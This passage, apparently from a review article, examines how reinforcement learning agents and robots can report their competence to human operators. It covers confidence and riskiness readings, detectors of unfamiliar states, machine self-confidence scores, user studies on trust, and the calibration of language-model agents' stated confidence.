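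Confidence is often low only because the choice doesn't matter. For example, a policy that picks each of two equally safe routes half the time has a confidence of 0. Sequeira and Gervasio extended these readings to more kinds of agent in their 2023 IxDRL toolkit and applied it to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper performed very well, but its average confidence was −0.8. For the foot joint, confidence peaked as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect.

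High confidence is no safer as a guide. Training raises the probability of actions that earned reward, using a formula that does not predict what will happen next. A robot trained where debris was harmless might drive onto debris with a probability of 0.97. On a field where debris throws it into craters, its confidence would still be 0.76.

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested whether policies at least become less decisive, meaning their entropy rises, in unfamiliar states. They trained agents on four levels of CoinRun, a game of running and jumping, and compared the policy's entropy on those levels with its entropy on new ones. They used only the agents from the 8 of 40 training runs that reached the maximum score. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that the policy has higher entropy in a randomly chosen unfamiliar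 state than in a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For fully trained agents, the AUC for detecting unfamiliar states from entropy ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, which Sedlmeier and colleagues call unreliable. Copies of the same agents saved after their first training update had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.78. Entropy became a worse warning sign as the agents got good at the game, perhaps because training made them decisive in unfamiliar states too.

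Riskiness should reveal situations in which a wrong move would be disastrous. For agents that learn action values, Sequeira and colleagues recommend the gap between the best and worst action, as in HIGHLIGHTS. Their StarCraft agent had no action values, so they used its action probabilities:

$$\mathcal{R}(t) = 2\left(\max_{a_1}\pi(a_1|s_t) - \max_{a_2 \neq a_1}\pi(a_2|s_t)\right) - 1$$

This version of riskiness is the gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely actions, and it leaves out the worst action. Suppose a robot with a crater above it moves left or right with equal probability and never moves up. Its riskiness is −1, the lowest possible, although moving up would destroy it. Sequeira and colleagues expect this version to resemble confidence, and in their results the two are almost the same.

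### Grouping runs and tracing causes

A single reading may mean little, but patterns over a whole run can show what is difficult for an agent. At every step of their 1,000 StarCraft runs, Sequeira and colleagues recorded the five readings above plus confidence and riskiness for each of the four unit types, 13 readings in all. They compared runs using dynamic time warping, which matches similar stretches of two sequences even if one unfolds more slowly, and then used an algorithm to merge similar runs into groups. Eight groups gave the best statistical fit, but one contained a single run, so they used the next best fit, which had seven.

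The average readings in each group were as follows. Marines and marauders are two kinds of infantry, and the headquarters is the building the agent has to destroy.

| Typical course of the run | Value | Confidence | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marauders attack the headquarters or a secondary target, and fail or die | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Marauders gain tanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
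| Marines attack an exposed headquarters, or die attacking a secondary target | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Marines gain tanks, then die at another target while the tanks wander | −0.69 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Marines gain aircraft, which destroy the headquarters | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Marines gain aircraft, but all the marines die (three runs) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Marines destroy both secondary targets, gain tanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 | −0.17 |

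Confidence was low in all three groups with tanks, which fits the agent's failure to learn what to do with them. But confidence was nearly as high in the group where marines often died attacking a secondary target (0.31) as in the main group where aircraft won the game (0.36), so an operator who saw only this reading would have had little reason to treat the two groups differently. The value reading separated them much better.

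The groups correspond to recognisable situations, which is impressive because the algorithm used neither scores nor outcomes. It did not label the groups, so somebody had to examine the events and watch replays to find out what the runs in each one had in common. The number of groups is also partly a matter of judgement. When Sequeira and Gervasio grouped runs of the game Breakout, 14 groups scored best on the statistical criterion, but they chose five because these were easier to work with.

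To find out what drives a reading, Sequeira and colleagues described each moment of the game by 529 features, such as the health of each force and its distance from the enemy. They trained a separate model to predict each reading from these features, and then applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted reading, $\phi_0$ is the average prediction, and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. The contribution is the change in the prediction when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

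Suppose, with invented numbers, that average confidence in using aircraft is 0.6. Adding the fact that the ground troops are fighting lowers the prediction to 0.2, and then adding that the aircraft are flying away from their target lowers it to −0.2. In the opposite order, the aircraft's direction lowers it to 0.4 and the fighting lowers it to −0.2. The fighting's contribution is the average of its two effects, −0.4 and −0.6, which is −0.5. The aircraft's direction contributes −0.3 by the same calculation.

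In a real run, confidence in the aircraft dropped suddenly at about step 85. The SHAP values and the replay both suggested that the aircraft had turned away from the headquarters to help ground troops that had started a fight. Sequeira and colleagues propose retraining the agent to keep its ground troops out of combat when it has aircraft. This advice is useful to a developer and much more specific than a low confidence value.

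However, SHAP explains the substitute model's predictions, not the agent's own network. A feature that accompanies low confidence may not cause it. Changing that feature in the simulator and measuring confidence again would be a better test. The substitute models may also be less accurate than they seem. The researchers split the data by individual steps, so steps from the same run, which are often nearly identical, could appear in both the training and test data. The models for goal conduciveness and incongruity were too inaccurate to use.

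### Detecting unfamiliar situations

None of the five readings directly measures whether the agent has met a situation before. The IxDRL toolkit adds one that does, called familiarity, along with a reading for how random the environment is. Familiarity requires an ensemble, a set of $K$ networks that each learn from a different random sample of the agent's experience to predict the next state:

$$\mathcal{F}(t) = 1 - \frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}^{K} d\left(s^i_{t+1}, s^j_{t+1}\right)$$

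Here $s^i_{t+1}$ is the next state predicted by network $i$, and $d$ is the distance between two predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the agent has plenty of experience, the networks should agree and familiarity should be close to 1, but where it has none, they may disagree because training hasn't pushed them toward the same prediction. Of the three agents that Sequeira and Gervasio tested, only Hopper had an ensemble of these networks. Its familiarity was close to 1, but they ran it only in the environment it had trained in, so the result doesn't show that familiarity falls in situations that are new to the agent.

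Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as unfamiliar, as Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) note in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. They define a transition, which is how the world responds to the agent's action, as unfamiliar if its probability differs from what it was in training. By this definition, a field that looks exactly like the training fields is unfamiliar if its debris throws the robot further than it did in training.

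Changes of that kind are the hardest to detect. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that a trained agent had to land. One of nine disturbances, such as noisy sensors or a jammed engine, began a third of the way through each episode. The detectors were scored by AUC, comparing disturbed and normal runs at the same moment in the flight. Ensemble disagreement, which familiarity is based on, had an average AUC of 0.72 across the nine disturbances. The best detector, which compares the predicted next state with the actual one, averaged 0.87.

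Several detectors caught noisy or missing sensor data almost perfectly. But the best score was 0.64 for a fault that altered the craft's motion only while its main engine was firing. To catch 95% of the steps affected by that fault, the best-scoring detector would also have flagged 88% of normal steps.

A detector that performs well on average can still sound its alarm too late. Mittag and colleagues set the alarm threshold of their best detector at the highest score it had given in normal flight, to avoid false alarms. The alarm then sounded an average of 272 steps after the disturbance began, out of the 334 steps that remained. For the main-engine fault, it never sounded in time. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms. The comparison covers only one task and one trained agent, so the detectors may rank differently for other tasks or agents.

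Unfamiliarity is also different from incompetence. An agent may cope well with a field unlike any it has seen, and it may fail half the time on a familiar layout. An operator who sees a low familiarity reading learns that test results may not apply, but not whether the robot will reach the goal.

### A display for the Amidar agents

Neither Sequeira and colleagues (2022) nor Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) ran a user study, and both papers describe their experiments as a first step towards finding out what the readings can offer. Research on classifiers is mixed on how people might respond. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve joint decisions. Displays of unfamiliarity may be more promising. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites research by Lee and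 Tok in which people performed better when they saw uncertainty displayed as distances within a model's internal representation.

Druce and colleagues built a display of this second kind for a reinforcement learning agent and tested it on people. They had seen their Amidar agent fail on slightly altered boards, and wanted users to know both how well it was doing and how far it was from its training data. Their display plotted two quantities as the game went on. One was value estimate error, which they calculated differently from Witty and colleagues:

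$$\mathrm{VEE} = \sum_{t=N}^{\infty}\left|\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\right|$$

Here $N$ is the current step, $\hat{Q}$ is the network's estimate of future reward, and $V$ is the reward the agent actually went on to earn. Taking absolute values keeps overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out.

The sum covers the whole game, so nobody can calculate it until the game ends. It works for a recording or a simulator, but an operator on a real mission would get it too late. Druce and colleagues suggest using the errors made so far instead, but they had not yet tried this. A low error also does not show that the agent plays well. An agent that expects to earn nothing and earns nothing has an error of 0. Because the errors add up, an agent that survives for 100 steps with an error of 2 at each looks worse than one that dies after five steps with an error of 10 at each.

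The other quantity was the distance to the nearest training sample:

$$\mathrm{DNTS}(s_N) = \min_{s^* \in \mathcal{S}}\left\|\mathcal{F}(s^*) - \mathcal{F}(s_N)\right\|_2^2$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of stored training states, and $\mathcal{F}(s)$ is the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer when it processes state $s$. Comparing screen images would be no use, because moving the player one square changes about as many pixels as moving it across the board. Witty and colleagues found that distances inside the network were largest on the boards where their agent played worst. But they also point out that a network could play badly because it treats different situations as the same, in which case the distance would be small just when a warning was needed.

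Below the plot, a short text interpreted the two quantities, and a panel showed "what if" tests. The software added a line segment to the current board, filled one in or moved the player, then simulated how the agent would do. A green border meant the agent would earn more than 75% of its normal average, and a red border meant it would earn less. These tests come closest to explaining competence, because they show how the agent would perform under named conditions. But the threshold depends on the agent's own average, so an agent that is equally poor on every board would get only green borders.

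### Eighteen participants

Druce and colleagues split 18 people into two groups, one that saw this display and one that saw the game without explanations. Everyone watched three agents in 12 video sequences and rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then looked at 36 still images from the game and predicted how each agent would perform.

| | With explanations | Without | p-value |
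|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 4.02 | 2.67 | 0.03 |
| Trust | 3.32 | 2.60 | 0.058 |

The abstract reports a statistically significant increase in both trust and acceptance, but the difference in trust was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value for trust matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. The group with explanations predicted the agents' performance only slightly better, and Druce and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

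The significant result shows that people preferred one interface, but it provides little evidence about the agents or whether people would put them to work. The four acceptance questions covered whether the interface was easy to use and whether it helped people understand how the player would do "in different game conditions". Only one of the two interfaces showed anything about different conditions, so its higher score is unsurprising.

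People with the display also had about 15 minutes of training with many examples, while the others had less than five. The longer training may have raised ratings on its own, by making people feel better informed or more obliged to the researchers. Participants attended in sessions of up to four people, and everyone in a session saw the same interface. With so few sessions, a talkative participant or a helpful answer from the experimenter could have shifted the averages.

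Every statement was worded positively, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would give high scores. That tendency alone cannot explain a difference between the groups, since both rated the same statements. It matters more for the ratings that only the explanation group gave. Druce and colleagues note that these averaged 4.01 for usability and 3.53 for satisfaction with the explanations, above the neutral 3, but the tendency to agree could have raised both averages.

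### Whether more trust was a success

Druce and colleagues treat the rise in trust as good news, but they built the display because such agents can be brittle. A user who understood this should trust the agents on the boards used in training and distrust them on many others. Even if the rise was real, a single average trust rating can't show whether any users made this distinction.

Some of the eight trust statements describe something desirable, such as knowing when the automated player deserves trust. But people can overestimate their ability to judge this. The prediction task tested that ability, and the display made little difference to the results. With 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement, so it doesn't show that the display misled anyone. Still, people may have come away feeling better informed than they were.

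The same research group had found this pattern before. In *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (2019), Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues gave 22 people explanations of a program that detects pedestrians. Trust and acceptance rose, but people became no better at predicting what the program would do.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a later study by the group, had more encouraging results. People with some experience of StarCraft II played a small battle and chose when to let an agent help. The researchers had designed the agent to fail in about a third of the attack waves, under specific conditions such as an enemy in the bottom left of the map combined with an odd number of marines, so participants had a reason to learn when it would fail. Their interface included a plot of the agent's confidence and explanations of individual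 actions.

After studying the explanations, participants used the agent more when it would do well and less when it would not, and they scored higher. Some even lured enemies out of the area where the agent failed. This behavior is much closer to calibrated trust than a higher questionnaire rating is. However, participants played first without explanations and then with them, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. The study also can't separate the effect of the confidence plot from that of the other explanations.

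The planted failures followed rules short enough to state in a sentence, but real failures may not. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues concluded that their Amidar agent had memorised good moves and that its choices had no further explanation. They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and does not know what he would do in another scene.

Even with simple rules, some participants understood correct explanations but did not believe them, because no human would fail in that way. Others saw a few failures, decided that the agent was terrible and were reluctant to use it again. The researchers made progress against these beliefs by having people read explanations aloud, reflect on them and compare clear examples of good and bad play. That takes a training session, which an operator checking a confidence reading during a mission will not have time for.

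## Telling operators the agent's predicted chance of success

An operator can understand the sentence "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal" without training. It describes the outcome she cares about, while policy entropy measures only how decisive the agent is about its next move. But the sentence is only as reliable as the calculation behind it, which depends on several choices she never sees.

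### From simulated drives to a phrase

Engineers call this kind of forecast machine self-confidence. In an early version by Hutchins and others, human experts specified in advance where a system's abilities would break down. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC, calculates the forecast automatically. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, divide it into five factors:

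- task interpretation, or how well the system has translated the user's wishes into a task
- model quality, or how well the system's model of the world matches reality
- solver quality, or how suitable its method of finding a policy is for this task
- outcome assessment, or how good the likely results are
- past experience, or how the system did on similar tasks.

They compare solver quality to an athlete's ability and outcome assessment to the state of the game. A very good athlete may be so far behind that winning is almost impossible. Similarly, the best possible policy may fail on a field where craters leave no safe route.

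The robot's sentence comes from outcome assessment. Software simulates the whole task many times with the agent's policy and records a result for each run, such as the total reward. The person evaluating the agent chooses a threshold, the worst result they would accept. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, then compare how far the results exceed the threshold with how far they fall short of it. For $n$ runs with results $z_i$ and a threshold $z^*$, the simplest version of their score is

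$$I_O = \frac{U - L}{U + L}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(z_i - z^*, 0), \qquad L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(z^* - z_i, 0).$$

$U$ is the average surplus over the threshold, counting runs that fall short as 0, and $L$ is the average shortfall. The score is 1 if every run beats the threshold and −1 if every run misses it.

Suppose that the robot simulates 100 drives of 30 moves each, with a threshold of 0. In 80 of them it reaches the goal and earns 70, and in the other 20 it ends in a crater and earns −130. Then $U = 0.8 \times 70 = 56$ and $L = 0.2 \times 130 = 26$, so the score is 30/82, or about 0.37. Conlon and colleagues label scores between 0.25 and 0.75 "good". (The formula printed in their paper has a different form and cannot give a negative score with a threshold of 0. Their robots did report "bad" and "very bad" confidence, so their software presumably used a correct version.)

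The value function already estimates the average reward, but Israelsen and colleagues consider it insufficient because an average doesn't show how much the results vary. A robot that earned exactly 30 on every drive would have the same average as the robot in the example, but its score would be 1. Designers can also rescale the rewards without changing the agent's behaviour, so a value of 30 means little to an operator.

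The average still determines whether the score is positive or negative, because $U - L$ always equals the average result minus the threshold. The spread affects only how far the score is from 0.

### How often "good confidence" comes true

The score is not a probability of success, although an operator could easily take it for one. If every drive takes 30 moves, as in the example, the phrases correspond to these success rates:

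| Report | Score | Success rate in the example | Meaning given to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | below −0.75 | below 21% | will fall far short of expectations |
| Bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | 21–53% | will fall short |
| Fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | 53–76% | equal chance of exceeding or falling short |
| Good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 76–93% | will exceed expectations |
| Very good | above 0.75 | above 93% | will greatly exceed expectations |

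In this example, a robot with an even chance of success would report "bad" confidence because a crater puts it 130 points below the threshold, while reaching the goal puts it only 70 above. The description of "fair" fits an even chance better. Weighing losses by their size is sensible, but the operator then needs to know that the phrase reflects both the chance of failure and its severity.

Changing the threshold also changes the phrase. With a threshold of 50, the robot has to reach the goal within 50 moves to do well enough. It still does so in 80 of the 100 runs, but $U$ falls to 16 and $L$ rises to 36, which gives a score of −0.38 and "bad" confidence for the same robot on the same field. Israelsen and colleagues suggest calculating the score for a range of thresholds, which would show the operator how much the forecast depends on the threshold.

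They also acknowledge that very different patterns of results can have the same score. Suppose one robot gains 2 points on each of 99 missions and loses 100 points on the last. Its score is 0.33. Another robot loses 1 point on each of 99 missions and gains 200 on the last, and its score is 0.34. Both would report "good" confidence, although the first nearly always succeeds and the second nearly always fails. For safety-critical work, the operator would need at least two figures, the chance of failure and the harm a failure would do.

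A simpler version of the score ignores the size of gains and losses and compares only how many runs end above and below the threshold. If a share $p$ of runs succeed, the score is $2p - 1$, so a robot that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.6. The score suits tasks that either succeed or fail, and an operator can convert it back into a probability.

The score's accuracy also depends on the number of simulations. A robot with a true success rate of 80% will usually succeed in 72 to 88 of 100 simulated drives. In the example, 72 successes would give a score of 0.16 and the phrase "fair", while 88 would give 0.60 and "good". Rare failures are a bigger problem because the simulations can miss them entirely. A robot that fails in 1% of drives has a 37% chance of completing 100 simulations without a failure, which would give it a score of exactly 1.

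A well-trained agent can still get a low score. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a delivery vehicle that had to reach its destination before a pursuer caught it. Its policy was the best possible for the road network, but in 10,000 simulated runs the pursuer caught it slightly more often than it escaped, so the score was negative. More training would not help this vehicle, but a different route or a later departure might. To tell whether a low score comes from poor training or from the task itself, the operator would also need the solver quality factor, which compares the agent's expected rewards with those of a trusted reference method.

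The same example shows how the choice of result can distort a forecast. The vehicle lost a little reward for every step on the road, so it scored badly if it evaded its pursuer for a long time, even though it was safe. The score measured the vehicle's ability to reach the goal quickly, so an operator who cared mainly about its survival would have needed a separate score.

### What 155 people did with the reports

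Conlon and colleagues (2022) tested whether these phrases helped the people supervising the robot. They randomly assigned each participant robots that gave either calculated or random reports, and that either drove well or made about half their moves at random. Every participant also did some tasks without reports. The robots had not learned their policy, so the results may not fully apply to reinforcement learning agents.

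Participants started each task with 5 points, which counted towards a bonus. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted the task and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. Calculated reports led to significantly fewer failures than no reports, and participants aborted more tasks. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people could tell from the reports which tasks were hard.

The paper reports an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one, but its test statistic and 904 tasks imply about 0.15. The test also treated the tasks as independent, although each participant contributed several, so the result is less certain than its p-value of below 0.0001 suggests.

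Fewer failures do not necessarily mean more successes, because an aborted mission doesn't reach the goal either. Aborting a hopeless drive is a good decision if the robot is carrying supplies that can wait, but it may be no better than a failure if a wounded soldier is waiting.

More seriously, the analysis of failures did not compare calculated reports with random ones. Any report, even a random one, might make people more careful. To show that the reports' accuracy prevented failures, the researchers would have had to find fewer failures with calculated reports than with random ones.

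The calculated reports may not always have been accurate, either. According to the paper, the software produced them by simulating the good policy. If it did this even for robots that made half their moves at random, those reports were too optimistic.

To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues calculated the control proportion of each drive:

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{participant}}}$$

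Here $a_{\text{robot}}$ and $a_{\text{participant}}$ are the numbers of moves made by the robot and the participant. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant 6, the control proportion is 0.6. It is 1 if the robot drives all the way and −1 if the participant does.

By this measure, people's reliance followed the reports, even when the analysis included random ones. But participants still let the robot do some of the driving after poor reports, and Conlon and colleagues think a bias towards automation may be worth investigating. The bonus is a simpler explanation. If a crossing takes 30 moves, a participant who drives the whole way safely keeps 2 points, as does one who aborts at the start. A participant who leaves all the driving to the robot keeps 5 points if it succeeds and none if it fails, so letting it drive earns more on average whenever its chance of success is above 40%. In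 the example above, a robot with a 45% chance would report "bad" confidence, but a participant who wanted the largest bonus should still let it drive.

The conference paper *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports better performance, more informed choices about who should drive, and increased trust. A project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists this paper and the first as products of the same experiment with 155 people, so the conference paper is not a replication. Its claim of increased trust has to be read alongside the questionnaire results from the same participants, which showed small rises in trust that were not significant even in one-sided tests (p = 0.06 for the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability).

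### Updating the forecast during a mission

A forecast made before the drive becomes outdated if the field changes. Simulating the task again at every step would keep it current but take a lot of computing. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, propose repeating the simulations only when the robot observes something its model did not predict. They call the method Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment, or ET-GOA. "Generalized" means the forecast can concern results other than reward, such as the number of craters hit or packages delivered.

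The trigger is the surprise index, the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one:

$$\mathrm{SI}(e) = \sum_{e':\, p(e') < p(e)} p(e')$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each possible observation, and $e$ is what the robot observed. A low index means the observation was surprising.

Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that the robot will have no craters in view, a 20% chance of one, a 7% chance of two and a 3% chance of three. If the robot detects one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it detects two, the index is 0.03. Conlon and colleagues set the trigger at 0.05, so two craters would prompt a new forecast and one would not. Finding unexpectedly few craters can also prompt a new forecast. If the model had predicted many craters and the robot found none, the new forecast would probably be better than the old one.

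With a trigger of 0.05, some surprises will happen by chance. If the model is right and the robot checks two independent quantities at each step, roughly one step in ten will trigger a new forecast, or about three in a drive of 30 moves. These needless forecasts do less harm than false alarms from a detector of unfamiliar situations, because the new forecast should be close to the old one and give the operator no reason to intervene.

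Conlon and colleagues tested the method in a simulated delivery task on a 50-by-50 grid. The agent had learned to drive to each of three destinations by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It trained without obstacles, so it had not learned to avoid them. Craters damaged it, and dust disturbed its movements. It could detect both within ten squares, and the surprise index used the number of each as its two quantities.

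The agent made 100 delivery attempts under each condition. In one condition it chose a destination at random, in another it chose the one with the best forecast before departure, and in the third it could also change its destination after a new forecast. When the obstacles stayed in place, the agent made significantly more deliveries with either kind of forecast than with random choice, and there was no difference between the two kinds. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the agent's knowledge, it made significantly more deliveries by updating the forecast than by either other method. The statistics imply that the choice of method accounted for about 23% of the variation in delivery success.

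In a second experiment, the agent had only one destination. Its predicted chance of success fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared, as it should have.

These results are useful, but the task favoured the method. The agent drove straight towards its destination, so it could avoid craters only by choosing a different destination. A policy that had learned to steer around them would probably gain less from the method. The agent also started with a correct map and an accurate simulator of its own movements, and no people took part in the study.

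### On a real robot

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, tested the method on a wheeled robot in a laboratory. The robot had to drive about four metres, either over sandbags included in its simulator, over sandbags missing from the simulator, or towards a cardboard box that unexpectedly blocked its path. The software compared the robot's position with the predicted one every second. Across 20 drives in each condition, positions were significantly more surprising when the sandbags or the box were missing from the simulator. The robot used a conventional planner and controller, not reinforcement learning.

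In a separate set of simulated drives, Conlon and colleagues varied the trigger from 0, which never prompts a new forecast, to 1, which always does. Raising the trigger made the forecasts more accurate (r = −0.75 between the trigger and the error) but increased computing time (r = 0.86). Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, while a new forecast took about 46 seconds on average.

That is a long time for a robot that is supposed to finish its drive within 60 seconds, because two new forecasts would take longer than the drive. The researchers did not count forecasting time towards this limit, but on a real mission the robot would have to stop and wait, or drive on while the operator relied on an outdated report.

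Each forecast also used only ten simulated drives. A robot with an 80% chance of success would succeed in all ten about 11% of the time. More simulations would make such flukes rarer but take even longer with the same computer and simulator.

The 2024 article describes a demonstration rather than a study with human participants. Conlon, the first author, played the supervisor. When an obstacle blocked the robot's path, he had to steer the robot around it by hand and then return control to it. This is a reasonable way to test whether the system works, but Conlon knew what the reports meant and what the robot could not do, so his reactions don't show how other operators would respond.

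The phrase "very good" also covered the top eighth of the scale in the 2022 study but the top quarter in the 2024 study. An operator who had learned from experience what "very good" meant on one robot could therefore be too optimistic about another.

*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, a project page, describes a later study in which 21 people explored an area with a live robot that updated its forecasts. The researchers wanted to know whether the updated forecasts helped participants divide their attention between the robot and other tasks. This is a realistic test because an operator who has to watch the robot constantly gains little from its reports, but the page gives no results.

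A crew also took a robot to the Mars Desert Research Station, where people rehearse missions to Mars. University of Colorado Boulder (2024) reports that the robot completed all the surveys the crew requested, despite some early problems with diagnostics. One of the main lessons was how to make the system robust enough to use outdoors in a spacesuit. *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025) is a study from the station. Completing every survey is good evidence that the robot was robust, but properly testing forecasts requires some missions to fail.

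### When the simulator is learned too

All these forecasts need a model that predicts what will happen after each action. The robots described so far used hand-built simulators. Where nobody can write an accurate simulator, an agent can learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The software then feeds each prediction back into the network to simulate a whole mission.

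Acharya and colleagues first used a decision tree to predict success on a small grid, then applied this approach to deep reinforcement learning. Draper, an engineering company involved in the work, describes an uncrewed aircraft that had to collect data from a radio tower without an adversary detecting it. Its self-assessment accounted for detections, data collected, battery life and environmental conditions. Israelsen and colleagues report that deep reinforcement learning agents with world models have produced well-calibrated long-term forecasts of success and failure in several noisy simulated tasks.

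A 2025 article, *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, also applies outcome assessment to an uncrewed aircraft, this time on a surveillance mission with several targets. The forecasts captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the most important results. The article discusses how to give people this information.

Small errors in a world model add up over a mission. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being realistic, about a quarter of simulated 30-move drives will contain at least one unrealistic step. Some of these errors won't matter, but one that moves a crater by one square could turn a simulated failure into a success.

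Errors that the policy and the world model share are harder to correct. For example, the robot that trained where debris was harmless has a policy that drives onto debris and a world model that predicts nothing will happen, because both learned from the same experience. The robot could therefore complete 100 simulated drives without a failure and report "very good" confidence on a field where debris throws it into craters. The surprise index would reveal the mistake only after debris had moved the robot, which might be too late.

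An ensemble of world models can help if their predictions differ on unfamiliar terrain. But if dangerous debris looks familiar, they may all predict that it is harmless. Developers therefore need to test forecasts in conditions the agent has not trained in, including some where it fails.

### Checking the forecasts

Developers can test forecasts of success by comparing them with results. About 90% of missions with a 90% forecast should succeed. This test requires the forecast to be a probability, or at least a stated range. Developers can't check a forecast of "good confidence" until someone decides how often a robot with that rating should succeed.

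Such checks also take many missions. A tester needs about 400 missions with a 90% forecast to estimate their success rate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. For missions with a 50% forecast, the tester needs over 1,000, because their results vary more. Running that many is manageable in a simulator, but if the simulator shares the world model's mistakes, wrong forecasts will look correct.

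Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, instead use the assumptions a robot's designers make, for example that its wheels grip the ground or that its camera can see the obstacles. The robot monitors how well these assumptions match its actual circumstances and uses this to assess its performance before, during and after a task. If the wheels begin to slip, the robot can lower its assessment before it fails. The method depends on designers recognising what they have assumed, which may be difficult for a learned policy. The developers of the Amidar agent, for instance, had not written down that it needed every enemy to be present.

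An assessment of this kind can also be wrong, so Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, added a second model that assesses the first. They judged the result by calibration and by how well it separated successes from failures. Adding the second model could greatly improve this separation. But the second model has to learn from examples of right and wrong assessments, so it may be unreliable in conditions that produce new kinds of mistakes.

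### Asking a language model how confident it is

Language-model agents usually have no simulator of the task, but a user can ask for the chance of success and the model will write a number. Reinforcement learning now plays a large part in training these agents, but a common form of it does not reward them for making that number accurate. The reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, whether the agent states a confidence of 10% or 99%.

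Developers can change this by subtracting a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Let $c$ be the stated confidence, and let $y$ be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the penalty is $(c - y)^2$ and the true chance of success is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $c = p$. Stating the true probability is therefore the best strategy. But training can teach the agent to estimate $p$ only for tasks like those it practises on, so its stated confidence may become inaccurate on unfamiliar ones.

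Confidence that is accurate on average can also be of little use. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 of 100 tasks and states a confidence of 70% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell which tasks to check. Another agent states 95% for half the tasks and 45% for the others, and both figures are right. It also succeeds at 70% of tasks overall, but its user can find most of the failures by checking the tasks rated 45%. Rabanser and colleagues use discrimination to measure how well confidence separates successes from failures. The second agent's discrimination is about 0.80, compared with 0.5 for the first.

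This difference may help explain why, in the 2026 tests by Rabanser and colleagues, recent models' calibration had improved but their discrimination on research tasks had not. The models may have lowered their predictions for every task. If an agent that succeeds 70% of the time used to predict a 95% chance of success on every task and now predicts 70%, its calibration is now perfect but its discrimination is still 0.5.

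The tests compared finished models, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning caused this pattern. They do suggest that users should be cautious about using stated confidence to decide which results to check. A user who checks only results with a stated confidence below 80% will miss most of the failures if the agent is as confident when it fails as when it succeeds.

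## Explaining single decisions to people who work with the agent

An operator who reads that the robot has "good confidence" still doesn't know why it just turned away from the goal. A decision explanation can give her the reason. If people could also use such explanations to judge how well the robot drives in general, developers would have little need to explain its competence separately.

Few researchers have checked what people conclude from these explanations. In a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 included a user study (cited in Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*).

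### Four ways to explain an action

A saliency map, like the importance maps of the Pong agents, colours the parts of the input that most influenced an action. On the cratered field, it might show bright green over the debris to the robot's right and a fainter patch over the nearest crater. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, made such maps for agents that play Pac-Man. Their method starts from the network's value for the chosen action and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the units that contributed, until every pixel $j$ has a share $R_j$:

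$$Q(s,a) = \sum_j R_j$$

The map shows which parts of the input the network used, but not how it used them. If debris is bright on the map, the robot could be avoiding it or heading for it.

Reward decomposition splits the action value by source of reward. The agent learns a separate value $Q_c$ for each source $c$ and picks the action with the highest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

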